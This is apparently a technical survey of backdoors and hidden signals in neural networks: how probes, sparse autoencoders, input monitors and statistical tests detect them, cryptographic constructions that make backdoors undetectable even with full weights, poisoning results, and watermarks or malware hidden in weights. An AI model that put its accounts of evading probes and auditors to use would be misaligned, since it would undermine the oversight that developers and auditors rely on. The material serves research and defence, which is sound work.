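Suppose a later layer reads a hidden feature linearly, by computing *w*·*x* + *b* from the activations *x*. A linear probe on *x* computes a score of the same form, and training can give it any *w* and *b*, including the layer's. A probe with the layer's *w* and *b* would make the same errors as the layer, so with enough labelled examples, a probe can read the feature about as well as the network does, or better.

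The number of examples required depends on the strength of the signal and the number of coordinates. The simplest probe uses the difference between two averages, here over *m* examples with the signal and *m* without it. The difference contains the code, plus noise that the averaging has not removed. If the matched filter separates the two classes by *D* standard deviations, this probe separates them by

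*D*² / √(*D*² + 2*n*/*m*).

The term 2*n*/*m* is the leftover noise from the two averages, summed over *n* coordinates. In the example, *D* is 3.2 and *n* is 4,096.

| Examples with the signal | Separation, with as many clean examples | AUROC, with as many clean examples | AUROC, with unlimited clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 1.07 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 2.39 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
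| Code already known | 3.20 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Clean examples are usually easy to get. An unlimited supply of them halves the leftover noise, which helps as much as doubling the number of examples in both classes.

A probe needs far fewer examples when the signal is stronger. At 10 standard deviations, ten examples per class give an AUROC of 0.99. Spreading the signal over more coordinates increases the number of examples needed. If a sender used a million activations from many layers and tokens but kept the reader at 3.2 standard deviations, 1,000 examples per class would give an AUROC of only 0.56. Getting back to 0.95 would take about 244,000 per class. Spreading can therefore defeat a probe only if the probe is trained on too few examples.

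A probe needs few positive examples to detect a feature that the model represents strongly, as Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes to recognize spam and dishonest answers from between 1 and 150 positive examples. With ten or fewer positives, using hundreds or thousands of negatives instead of a matching number raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. With 50 or more, the gain was close to zero. Doubling the set of positives with examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but expanding it tenfold or twentyfold this way hurt performance, possibly because the probes learned the style of the generated text. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is a simple concept for a modern model, and a signal designed to be faint could need many more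 examples.

Superposition alone does not prevent accurate probing when labels are plentiful. *SynthSAEBench* packs 16,384 artificial features into 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent features had an average AUROC of 0.9999.

### Searching without labelled triggers

An auditor without labelled triggers could try the covariance test, but in a network the direction with the most variance probably reflects strong ordinary features. The usual alternative is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions out of a large learned set. Auditors hope that each learned direction, with its on-off signal, will match one of the model's features.

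SAEs recover features less well than probes trained on labels, even on data made to suit SAEs. On *SynthSAEBench*, the best SAE had an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for the probes. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected. When features varied more in strength, every SAE's F1 fell, because weak activations were hard to distinguish from interference.

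Rare features are especially hard for an SAE to learn, because it is trained mainly to reconstruct the activations accurately. If the signal in the 4,096-coordinate example appears in one sample in 1,000, it accounts for about 0.00025% of the total power, so leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that rarer features also get smaller training updates for the same error in the learned direction, and proposes a correction.

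Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on 3,200 artificial features in 100 dimensions, some active much more often than others. The two main designs accounted for 71% of the variance but matched only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of which belonged to the most frequently active features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that, in another artificial test, SAEs learned strong features more reliably than weak ones.

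The same thing can happen with real images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for the learned feature that best matched birds with purple underparts. None of the four images retrieved for that feature showed such a bird, which the paper attributes to the training set having too few of them.

More data helps, but an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately without having found every feature. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs learn to reconstruct activations well with much less data than they need to find the same features on repeated runs. None of this work gives a strength or frequency below which SAEs miss features in a language model, because nobody has a full list of the features to check against.

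### Triggers missing from the auditor's data

A probe or SAE cannot detect a backdoor that does not activate on any of the auditor's data. An auditor with access to the weights could instead start from a suspicious direction and search for inputs that activate it.

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write text that activates a given direction in another model. They tested it on 48 small planted backdoors, giving it the direction that each backdoor reads. The trigger was a theme, such as Norway or violins, for 32 of the backdoors and a three-digit code for the other 16.

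For the themes, 69% of the generated texts named the trigger, counting only the better of each direction's two signs, or 35% counting both. None of the texts named a numeric code. Searching a large collection of ordinary text for passages that activate the direction succeeded 49% of the time on a subset of the themes and 5% of the time on the codes.

Codes may be harder to find because an auditor learns little from near misses. Texts about Scandinavia might partly activate a direction for Norway, but the numeric backdoors responded to only 4.5% of codes chosen to resemble the right one. An auditor who knew the format could try all thousand three-digit codes, but a longer code would rule this out. The test was also easier than a real audit because the method was given the correct direction, which an auditor would first have to find among thousands of candidates.

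### Codes that change with context

A network could change its code, as a careful radio sender does, if the context, such as the topic of the text, determined which of several directions both an early layer and a later layer used.

The best single linear probe would then use the average of the codes. With 16 orthogonal codes used equally often, the separation falls from 3.2 to 3.2/√16, or 0.8. The best possible AUROC is then 0.71, however many labelled examples the auditor has. An auditor who knows which contexts go with which code can train 16 separate probes and restore the AUROC to 0.99, but needs about 16 times as many examples. The network also has to store all 16 codes and the rule for choosing between them, which gives someone inspecting the weights more to find.

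Small trained networks can develop a code that changes over time. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which Sharma and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to repeat each input after a fixed delay. In some networks, the direction storing an input rotated at each step and lined up with the readout when it was time to repeat that input. A probe trained on the most recent inputs could therefore miss older ones. Much of this analysis used networks with two dimensions, so it is weak evidence about language models.

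### Nonlinear readers

The parity argument assumes that the later layer reads the feature linearly, but real layers apply cut-offs. A cut-off on one neuron can remove small false readings, but it can't raise the AUROC because it never reverses the order of two scores. When two rarely active features share one dimension, a linear readout reconstructs both poorly but still ranks inputs almost perfectly for either one. Garg and colleagues similarly prove that adding a constant and a cut-off to each linear readout doesn't greatly increase the number of features a layer can store accessibly.

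When many features are active at once, a nonlinear reader could recover features that a linear probe can't. Garg and colleagues show that reading every feature linearly takes a number of dimensions roughly proportional to *k*², where *k* is the number of active features, while nonlinear methods need a number roughly proportional to *k*. Ignoring logarithms, going from 10 active features to 100 multiplies the dimensions needed by about 100 for linear readouts and about 10 for nonlinear ones. But the nonlinear method in the proof solves an optimization problem for each input, and a few transformer layers might only approximate it.

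A linear probe can also fail to read a feature that depends on a combination of other features. Suppose the trigger is on when exactly one of two independent features is present, and each is present half the time. The average activations are the same with and without the trigger, so a linear probe does no better than guessing. A layer with two neurons could easily detect the combination.

However, the output of that layer is a new feature. If later layers read it linearly, the parity argument applies to a probe placed after that layer. A nonlinear reader therefore protects the signal only up to the layer where it is read. The auditor could also train a nonlinear probe at the earlier layer, though this would probably require more labelled examples.

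Probes can also find combinations that nobody planted. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights almost always lets a linear probe read the combination of any two features. A probe may therefore succeed on a combination that the network never uses.

### Directions that are too costly to find

A direction can be fixed, linear and active in the auditor's data but still take too much computation to find. If the reader is one neuron in a layer of 16,384, an auditor can check every neuron. If it is an equal mix of two neurons, the auditor has about 134 million pairs to check, and with three neurons the number of combinations rises to over 700 billion. A test that flags 0.1% of directions unrelated to the backdoor would raise about 134,000 false alarms among the pairs.

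Looking for statistical traces of the signal may not avoid this difficulty. In the problem that Székely and colleagues studied, an exhaustive search needed far fewer samples than any known fast method. Labelled examples remove the difficulty because an auditor can average them in a single pass through the data, so this protection lasts only as long as the auditor can't produce the trigger. To keep the trigger secret even from someone with the full weights, a designer could base it on a problem that cryptographers believe no feasible computation can solve.

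## Proofs about undetectable backdoors

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable, and that a few stay undetectable even when an auditor has every weight. Each proof depends on a definition of "undetectable" and on assumptions about the network, and ordinary trained models meet few of those assumptions.

### Detection as a test between two distributions

Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so a clean training procedure defines a probability distribution over finished models. A procedure that plants a backdoor defines another. In the standard test, the auditor receives a model from one of the two distributions, chosen by a fair coin flip, and has to say which.

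How well any auditor can do depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions. If they produce weights *w* with probability densities *p*(*w*) and *q*(*w*), the distance is

TV = ½ ∫ |*p*(*w*) − *q*(*w*)| d*w*.

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no models in common. The best possible test is right with probability ½ + TV/2, so at a distance of 0.1 it is right 55% of the time. Its false-alarm and miss probabilities add up to 1 − TV. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley used the same sum for a warden trying to detect a radio transmission.

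A backdoor is statistically undetectable if this distance is close to zero, because then no test works well, however much computing power it uses. It is computationally undetectable if no test that runs in feasible time does noticeably better than guessing. The distance may still be close to 1, in which case an auditor with unlimited time would almost always be right. Proofs of computational undetectability show that a fast test for the backdoor would also solve some problem that cryptographers believe has no fast solution, so the guarantee depends on that belief being correct.

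### A trigger protected by a digital signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such definitions and proofs. Its example is a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key and sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as different final digits in the amount requested. The key holder can work out a small change that acts as the trigger for any input, whereas the trigger on the road sign was always the same sticker.

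One construction uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can produce a signature for any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't forge one. The backdoored model contains a signature checker alongside the original classifier. The checker treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier's output if the signature is valid.

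Goldwasser and colleagues construct a backdoor that works for any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert). No feasible search can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even if the searcher has all the weights. Seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one, a property they call non-replicability.

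An auditor limited to queries therefore can't find the backdoor, and an auditor who wants to train a probe on triggered inputs can't produce any. However, the construction hides only the trigger, so someone reading the weights might notice the checker.

The checker can survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function and gradient descent never changes it. But such a network would be suspicious, because training on new data changes an ordinary network's weights.

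### A secret direction in random weights

Hiding a backdoor from an auditor with white-box access is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues hid one in networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. The trainer draws these weights from a known distribution, keeps them fixed and fits only the output stage. A dishonest trainer follows the same procedure on the same data and tampers only with the random numbers.

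One version uses ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Each neuron has a vector of weights, one for each of the *d* inputs. A clean trainer draws these vectors from N(0, *I*), so every weight is an independent Gaussian number with variance 1. The dishonest trainer draws them from

N(0, *I* + *θvv*ᵀ),

where *v* is a secret direction of length 1. The weight vectors then have variance 1 + *θ* along *v* and variance 1 in every direction at right angles to it.

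This is the same kind of signal as a radio code reused with random signs and strengths. Each neuron's weight vector is one sample, and *v* is the code. A network with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons gives the auditor 4,096 samples in 4,096 dimensions, so the covariance threshold is 1. If *θ* is 0.5, the signal is below the threshold, and the direction with the most variance gives almost no information about *v*. The key holder can project the weight vectors onto *v* and compare their variance with 1. The excess of 0.5 is about 23 standard deviations above what is expected by chance.

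To use the backdoor, the key holder adds a multiple of *v* to an input, which makes the values arriving at the neurons more variable. Because the neurons discard negative values, their average output rises, and the classifier's answer changes from no to yes when the average passes a threshold. The backdoor can't change a yes to a no.

*v* is sparse, unlike a radio code. At most about √*d* of its entries are non-zero, or 64 out of 4,096, so the trigger changes few of the inputs. Checking the inputs one at a time still wouldn't reveal it. If the 64 entries are equal in size, each raises the variance of the weights on its own input by 0.8%, but that variance already differs by about 2.2% by chance.

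The energy detector does slightly better. In this example, the sum of the squared weights is 0.35 standard deviations higher than in a clean network, which gives an AUROC of 0.60. That advantage stays the same if the numbers of inputs and neurons grow together, so strict undetectability requires *θ* to shrink as the network grows. This matters because Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch the proof for this version.

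### Detectable in principle, infeasible to detect

An auditor with unlimited time could examine every set of 64 inputs and check whether the weights on that set vary unusually in some direction. This search uses the sparsity of *v*, which the covariance test does not. It needs a number of neurons that grows roughly as √*d* log *d*, and the number in the construction grows in proportion to *d*, so the search succeeds once the network is large enough. But with 4,096 inputs there are already about 10<sup>142</sup> sets to examine.

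Statisticians call the problem of finding such a direction sparse PCA. The evidence that no fast method can solve it comes from another problem, called planted clique. Imagine a million people, where any two are friends with probability one half. Groups of more than about 40 people who are all friends practically never occur by chance. If someone secretly picked 200 people and made them all friends, an exhaustive search would find the group. But the known fast methods need a group of roughly √*n* people, where *n* is the total number of people, so they need about 1,000 here. A fast test for the planted direction would also detect planted groups that are too small for any known fast method.

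The other version of the construction uses neurons that apply a cosine, known as random Fourier features. The weight vectors have almost exactly the usual variance along the construction's secret direction, so the covariance test can't detect it, but their distribution has an unusual shape. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) includes a plot in which the weights bunch into evenly spaced bands along that direction. Cryptographers call this kind of distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because of the bands. Székely and colleagues studied similar data.

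A fast test for the bands would solve worst-case lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The hardness of these problems is a safer assumption than planted clique, because the test would have to solve even the hardest lattice problems, while the clique conjecture concerns typical random graphs. The backdoor has a practical weakness, though, because its trigger is always the same vector. Anyone who sees an input before and after triggering can subtract one from the other to get the key.

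Collins and colleagues built this version with ordinary scientific software and compared the weights and behaviour of backdoored and clean models. They found no difference. This supports the claim that the construction works in practice, but the failure of a few standard tests is only weak evidence that no cleverer fast test exists. The argument against such a test still depends on lattice problems being hard.

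### Deep networks and unlimited computing power

An auditor with unlimited computing power could detect all of these backdoors. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that some backdoors are safe even from that auditor. Their theorem covers networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a random Gaussian matrix that compresses *n* inputs into a much smaller number *m* of outputs, and training leaves it unchanged.
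- The later layers stretch or shrink the distance between any two points only by bounded factors.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

Any efficient training procedure for such networks has a backdoored counterpart that also gives the trainer a secret vector *z*. The total variation distance between the clean and backdoored models is of order √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 inputs compressed to 100, this is 0.1. If the constant and logarithmic factors multiplied to 1, the best possible auditor would correctly judge whether a model was clean or backdoored 55% of the time.

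Making the distance ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much compression. Bogdanov and colleagues also found a fast test with an advantage of order √(*m*/*n*), so their bound is nearly tight.

The first layer maps *z*, a vector of +1s and −1s, almost to zero, so adding *z* to an input changes every coordinate but hardly changes the output. In spread-spectrum terms, *z* is a code spread evenly over all the input coordinates. Someone who correlates the weights with *z* finds far too little variance, whereas the ReLU construction has too much.

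Unlimited computing power doesn't help the auditor, because clean networks contain such vectors too. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of +1s and −1s, so many that nearly every random matrix maps some of them almost to zero. Planting one more barely changes their number. The dishonest trainer's advantage is knowing one of these vectors, which nobody else can feasibly compute from the weights if lattice problems are hard.

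The backdoor lets a dishonest trainer produce pairs of distant inputs with nearly equal outputs, but not choose a behaviour. The trainer could alter every pixel of a picture and have an image-matching system treat it as the original, but couldn't make a coding assistant insert security holes when the year is 2024. Bogdanov and colleagues leave stronger kinds of control as an open question. They also suggest a benign use, in which a developer proves ownership of a model by revealing *z*.

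Their demonstration used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. The network turned each picture into a list of numbers from which a linear classifier could name the garment with about 89% accuracy. For one example picture of an ankle boot, the altered version's output was much closer to the original's than another boot's was. But the first layer compressed 784 pixels only to 256 numbers, so √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57 and the theorem guarantees little concealment at this size. They did not calculate the actual distance.

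In separate tests on single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the planted vector produced an output of length less than 4 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. The best vectors found by three search methods produced outputs of length 0.03 to 0.13. Under the theorem, the planted vectors were too extreme to be hidden from an observer with unlimited computing power, so any concealment in these tests works at best against observers with limited computing power.

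### What the secret key is worth

Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can do with what anyone else can feasibly do. A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder an advantage. In their construction, the strength grows roughly as 2<sup>*n*/*m*</sup>.

They report that the 2022 cosine construction has a strength below 1, a point they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. An outsider can efficiently find input changes that work better than the secret trigger, so the key, though it may be undetectable, gives its holder no special power over the model.

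A similar problem affects the ReLU example. Suppose *θ* is 0.5, ordinary inputs have length 1 and the trigger has length 2. Adding the trigger raises the neurons' average output from 0.40 to 1.06. Adding a vector of the same length in almost any other direction raises it to 0.89, which would also pass a threshold set close to the ordinary level. The secret direction is therefore only a little more useful than a random one.

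### Backdoors in obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows how a dishonest developer could backdoor any neural network so that the backdoor is undetectable even with white-box access and outsiders can't replicate it. The result assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets, so the backdoored model is compared with a clean model that has also been obfuscated. The method, indistinguishability obfuscation, rewrites programs so that nobody can feasibly tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour.

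The result extends to language models if there is a suitable way to hide a trigger in natural-looking text. But it is purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes this kind of obfuscation as still impractical. Developers don't release obfuscated models today, so one would stand out.

### Why no detector works against every backdoor

A single detector might still catch most backdoors without knowing how the attacker planted them. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli et al., 2024) studies whether one could work against all of them. In the paper's model, an attacker replaces part of the training data with samples from a different distribution, and a standard procedure then trains the network. The detector must work for every pair of clean and backdoor distributions that barely overlap.

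If there are infinitely many possible data points, every detector does no better than a coin flip on some pair, even if it has all the training data and the exact clean distribution. If the number of possible data points is finite, the amount of training data the detector needs grows at least as fast as the square root of that number. Reaching a 10% error rate on MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of handwritten digits, would require more than 10<sup>942</sup> training pictures.

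Detection is possible when there are few possible data points. If there are ten, and a tenth of the training data has been replaced, Pichler and colleagues' positive result guarantees an error rate below 10% with about 26,500 samples. The detector can count how often each data point occurs and compare the counts with the clean distribution.

The impossibility result concerns the worst case over all distributions, including many that no real dataset resembles. Pichler and colleagues note that detectors do work in specific settings. Their result means that a detector must assume something about the data or the attack. They also found that almost all published defences are tested only on backdoored models, so their false positive rates on clean models are unknown.

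### Backdoors installed through training data

The cryptographic constructions assume an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers. Many attacks on language models instead use poisoning, in which the attacker adds training examples that pair triggers with the unwanted response. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who relies on the labels of such examples can't achieve cryptographic secrecy.

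The attacker knows the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, but the model has to learn it from examples with and without the trigger. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the model must have learned the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, because only the examples depend on the attacker's secret rule.

A defender can therefore recover any rule that can feasibly be learned, using no more examples than the attacker did. Other rules never get into the model. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is in the model's prompt, a defender with white-box access can read it, and if it is in the weights, it got there through the labels.

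This resembles the parity argument for probes, except that the defender matches the attacker's training run instead of a later layer.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each position had a secret weight, and a list was a trigger if the weighted sum of its numbers left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The defender trained the same base model to classify lists as triggers or non-triggers.

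With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the results for the four models were as follows, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Rule | Accuracy of the backdoor on new lists | Accuracy of the defender on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Hard | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

Under the hard rule, the backdoored models reached 0.82 to 0.87 accuracy on their training lists. They had memorized many of the examples without learning the rule.

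The hard rule first correlates the input with a secret code spread over every position, as a matched filter does. It then takes the remainder of the total, which makes the rule hard because the label gives almost no information about any single number. If the rule compared the total with a fixed threshold instead, simple averaging would reveal the code. However, a rule with only 16 numbers is too small for cryptographic security, so it shows only that ordinary training fails on such rules.

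In another experiment, an input was a trigger if it contained every string in a secret set of one to ten strings. Kaneko tried six sample sizes, from 30 to 10,000 examples, to measure how many each side needed to get the error down to 5%. The typical requirement was either the same for both sides or one sample size larger for the defender.

The defender in that comparison received correct labels. In a more realistic version, an existing method searched the backdoored model for likely triggers, and the labels came from the model's own responses. This worked as well as correct labels for one or two strings and usually needed one step more data for three to eight. For ten strings, most runs failed to reach the target even with 10,000 examples.

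The defender also did about as well as the attacker on three published attacks. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the backdoor's average accuracy was 0.86 and the defender's was 0.84. The averages were 0.79 and 0.80 when the trigger was a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 when it was a statistical pattern of words.

The argument assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, and it concerns recovering the rule rather than detecting that a model has a backdoor. It also excludes attackers who choose the training inputs to suit a secret key, tamper with the randomness or write the weights directly. Kaneko points out that the known cryptographic backdoors all use methods of this kind, including one that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights.

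### Catching a trigger when it arrives

A monitor that checks each input to a deployed model has an advantage over an auditor who examines the model beforehand, because if someone uses the backdoor, the trigger is in an input the monitor checks. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, analyzes this situation as a game.

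The attacker chooses a function and a distribution of inputs. One input is then drawn at random from that distribution as the trigger. The attacker has to produce a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a fraction *ε* of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to determine which pair it received.

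Defence is possible only if the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger might make the clean and backdoored cases look exactly alike, for example by starting with a function that already had a backdoor and moving the backdoor elsewhere.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chance of failure is proportional to *ε* times the VC dimension of the class of functions, until it reaches the failure rate of guessing. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For a class with a VC dimension of a billion, this defence is reliable only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion.

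The defender collects the suspect function's answers on random inputs, uses them to predict its answer on the input in question, and compares the prediction with the answer the function actually gives. Because the backdoor affects so few inputs, the random sample probably contains none of them, so the prediction follows the original function. The defender can make the prediction more reliable by repeating this with fresh samples and taking a vote.

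If a fast algorithm can learn the class of functions, this defence is also fast. But defence can be easier than learning, as decision trees show. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs tends to need a long series. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender can count the questions and flag inputs that need too many. This is a simple example of detecting a trigger from how a model reaches its answer.

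If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, however, no fast defence works for every circuit of reasonable size. An attacker who chooses the circuit can make the trigger look like any other input, even to a defender who has the circuit's full description. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether shallow circuits, which have far fewer steps in sequence, can be defended efficiently.

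### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare how a user might remove an undetectable backdoor to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. They credit the comparison to Or Zamir.

Their method develops an older idea for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting whole numbers modulo 10 gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find 3 + 4, a user can pick a random number, say 8, and have the program compute 3 + 8, which is 1, and 4 − 8, which is 6. The user then has the program add 1 and 6, which gives 7. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

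A backdoor can corrupt the answer for one chosen input, but corrupting the answers for most random inputs would ruin the model's accuracy. The defender therefore works out the answer for the suspicious input from the model's answers on random ones. To do this, the defender only needs to query the model and doesn't have to assume anything about how the attacker built it.

The method needs the true answers to follow a pattern that connects different inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the true answers are close to those of a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function (a class that includes shallow decision trees). Nobody knows of a comparable pattern for the right response to a prompt in ordinary language.

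The 2022 paper proposed averaging the model's answers over small random changes to the input. This method works only if the random changes are larger than the attacker's trigger, so an attacker who knows the size of the changes can defeat it by making the trigger larger.

### Which assumptions a trained language model meets

Trained language models meet some of these assumptions, but not the ones behind the strongest guarantees of concealment.

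| Result | Main assumption | Does a trained language model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | The attacker can add a checker to the model | Yes, if the attacker controls the weights, but the checker may be visible in them |
| Secret direction, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | One hidden layer of untrained random weights | No |
| Secret vector, Bogdanov and colleagues | A fixed random first layer, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and whole-number inputs | Only in having discrete inputs |
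| Obfuscated backdoor, Kalavasis and colleagues | Honest developers obfuscate their models | No |
| No universal detector, Pichler and colleagues | The detector assumes almost nothing about the data or the attack | Yes, but real detectors can assume more |
| Recovering the trigger rule, Kaneko | The secret enters only through labels, and the defender has labelled triggers | Sometimes, though labelled triggers are rare |
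| Defence by relearning, Christiano and colleagues | A random trigger and functions that are feasible to learn | Unknown |
| Removal, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) | The true answers follow a simple mathematical pattern | Not for language in general |

The first layer of a language model differs from the one in the theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues, although both compress their input. The language model's layer converts a choice among tens of thousands of tokens into a few thousand numbers. Training changes this layer, and its input marks a single token with a 1 and all the others with 0, so adding a vector of +1s and −1s would produce something that isn't text. Later layers also rescale their activations to a standard size, which can map distant points to the same place.

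The main obstacle for constructions based on a secret direction is that nobody has a formula for the distribution of a clean trained model's weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes this problem in its attempt to adapt the sparse PCA approach to trained image classifiers. The original proof requires a known distribution because it shows that backdoored weights resemble draws from a specific Gaussian. The proof also covers only a single layer, whereas a signal in a deep network has to persist through the layers that follow.

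The missing distribution is also a problem for the auditor. In a random network, every direction should have variance 1, so any variance reliably above 1 is suspicious, but a trained network has no such baseline.

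## Experiments with faint signals planted in weights

The strongest proofs don't cover trained networks, but several teams have planted faint signals in these networks and measured how well the signals survive and who can find them. Some of the signals only store data, while others are part of a working backdoor.

### A CDMA watermark in the weights

The TATTOOED watermark lets a company prove that a stolen model is its own. To mark a model, Pagnotta and colleagues replace its weights *W* with

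*W* + *γCb*.

*b* is the owner's message, with each bit written as +1 or −1. For each bit, *C* contains a separate random code of +1s and −1s, with one entry per weight. *γ* sets the strength of the signal. Every bit changes every weight slightly. To read a bit, the owner correlates the weights with that bit's code and takes the sign of the result.

Suppose a model has 10 million weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the owner adds 1,000 bits with *γ* = 0.0001. When the owner correlates the weights with one bit's code, that bit contributes 10 million × 0.0001, or 1,000. The original weights add noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 × √10,000,000, or about 63, and the other 999 bits add noise with a standard deviation of about 10. The combined noise is about 64, so the bit is about 16 standard deviations from zero. If the owner first subtracts a stored copy of the original weights,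 only the noise from the other bits remains, and each bit is about 100 standard deviations from zero.

The mark typically shifts a weight by 0.0032, about a sixth of the weights' standard deviation, and adds 2.5% to their variance. With 10 million weights, an auditor can measure the variance to within about 0.045%, so the increase would be obvious to anyone who knew the clean variance. An auditor who doesn't know it faces the SNR wall, because the energy detector works only if the auditor can predict the clean variance to within about 1.25% either way.

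Reusing a mark makes it less secure, as in other kinds of watermarking. If 50 models with unrelated weights carry the same message and codes, averaging them reduces the noise on each weight to 0.0028 but leaves the mark at 0.0032. The average then has an overlap of about 0.75 with the mark, which is enough to recognize the mark in other models and partly remove it.

### How well the watermark survived

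Pagnotta and colleagues embedded a 152-bit text in the weights of four small networks. Accuracy fell from 84.35% to 84.30% on photographs, from 97.57% to 97.45% on handwritten digits and from 57.77% to 57.32% on sound recordings. A language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly, from 155.6 to 154.6.

Further training did not remove the mark. In one test, Pagnotta and colleagues trained a network on 30,000 images, marked it, and trained it on 30,000 new images for another 1,000 passes. They could still read every bit of the mark. The mark also survived four versions of REFIT, a method designed to remove watermarks by fine-tuning.

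Setting weights to zero destroyed the model long before it destroyed the mark:

| Weights set to zero | Accuracy of the model | Message bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84.3% | 100% |
| 50% | 80.7% | 100% |
| 75% | 10.0% | 100% |
| 99% | 10.0% | 100% |
| 99.75% | 10.0% | 90.3% |

There were ten kinds of image, so 10% accuracy is no better than guessing. A thief who wants a working model therefore can't remove the mark this way. In a separate test on 100 networks, the owner's check identified all 50 marked ones and raised no false alarms.

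The evidence for secrecy is much weaker. Pagnotta and colleagues compared weight histograms for one small digit-reading network with and without the mark and found them nearly identical. They also argue that nobody can detect the mark without the codes, but the energy detector doesn't need them.

The strength of the mark in these tests is also unclear. The reported value of *γ* is 0.09, 900 times the value in the example. With that value, the formula would shift each weight by about 1.1 for a 152-bit message. Such a large shift is hard to reconcile with unchanged accuracy and a matching histogram, so the software may have scaled the codes in a way the formula omits.

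### Detecting hidden data in weights

Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2024) showed in *Do You Trust Your Model?* that the same coding can store malicious files in a model's weights. They reported that statistics on the weights did not reveal the files and that the files survived pruning and fine-tuning.

Steganalysis tools, which detect hidden data, have mostly targeted a simpler method that overwrites the last few bits of each weight. A standard 32-bit weight has one bit for its sign, eight for its scale and 23 for its precise value. Changing the last few of those 23 bits hardly changes the weight.

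Gilkarov and Dubin (2023), in *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks*, describe their work as the first steganalysis of model weights. One of their methods trains a network to compress and rebuild the weights of clean models, then flags any model that it rebuilds badly. Detection was almost perfect when the hidden data reached the more significant of the 23 fraction bits in each weight, but poor when it occupied only the least significant ones. The last bits of a trained weight probably look random, so replacing them with other random-looking bits is hard to detect.

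A year later, *Model X-Ray* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2024) turned the weights into greyscale pictures and trained an image network to separate clean models from altered ones. The detector classifies a new model by whether its picture is closer to the clean or the altered examples. Training took at most six models, compared with about 40,000 for the earlier detector. The new detector consistently found data that filled 25% of the bits, and in some cases 6%, including in network types absent from its training set.

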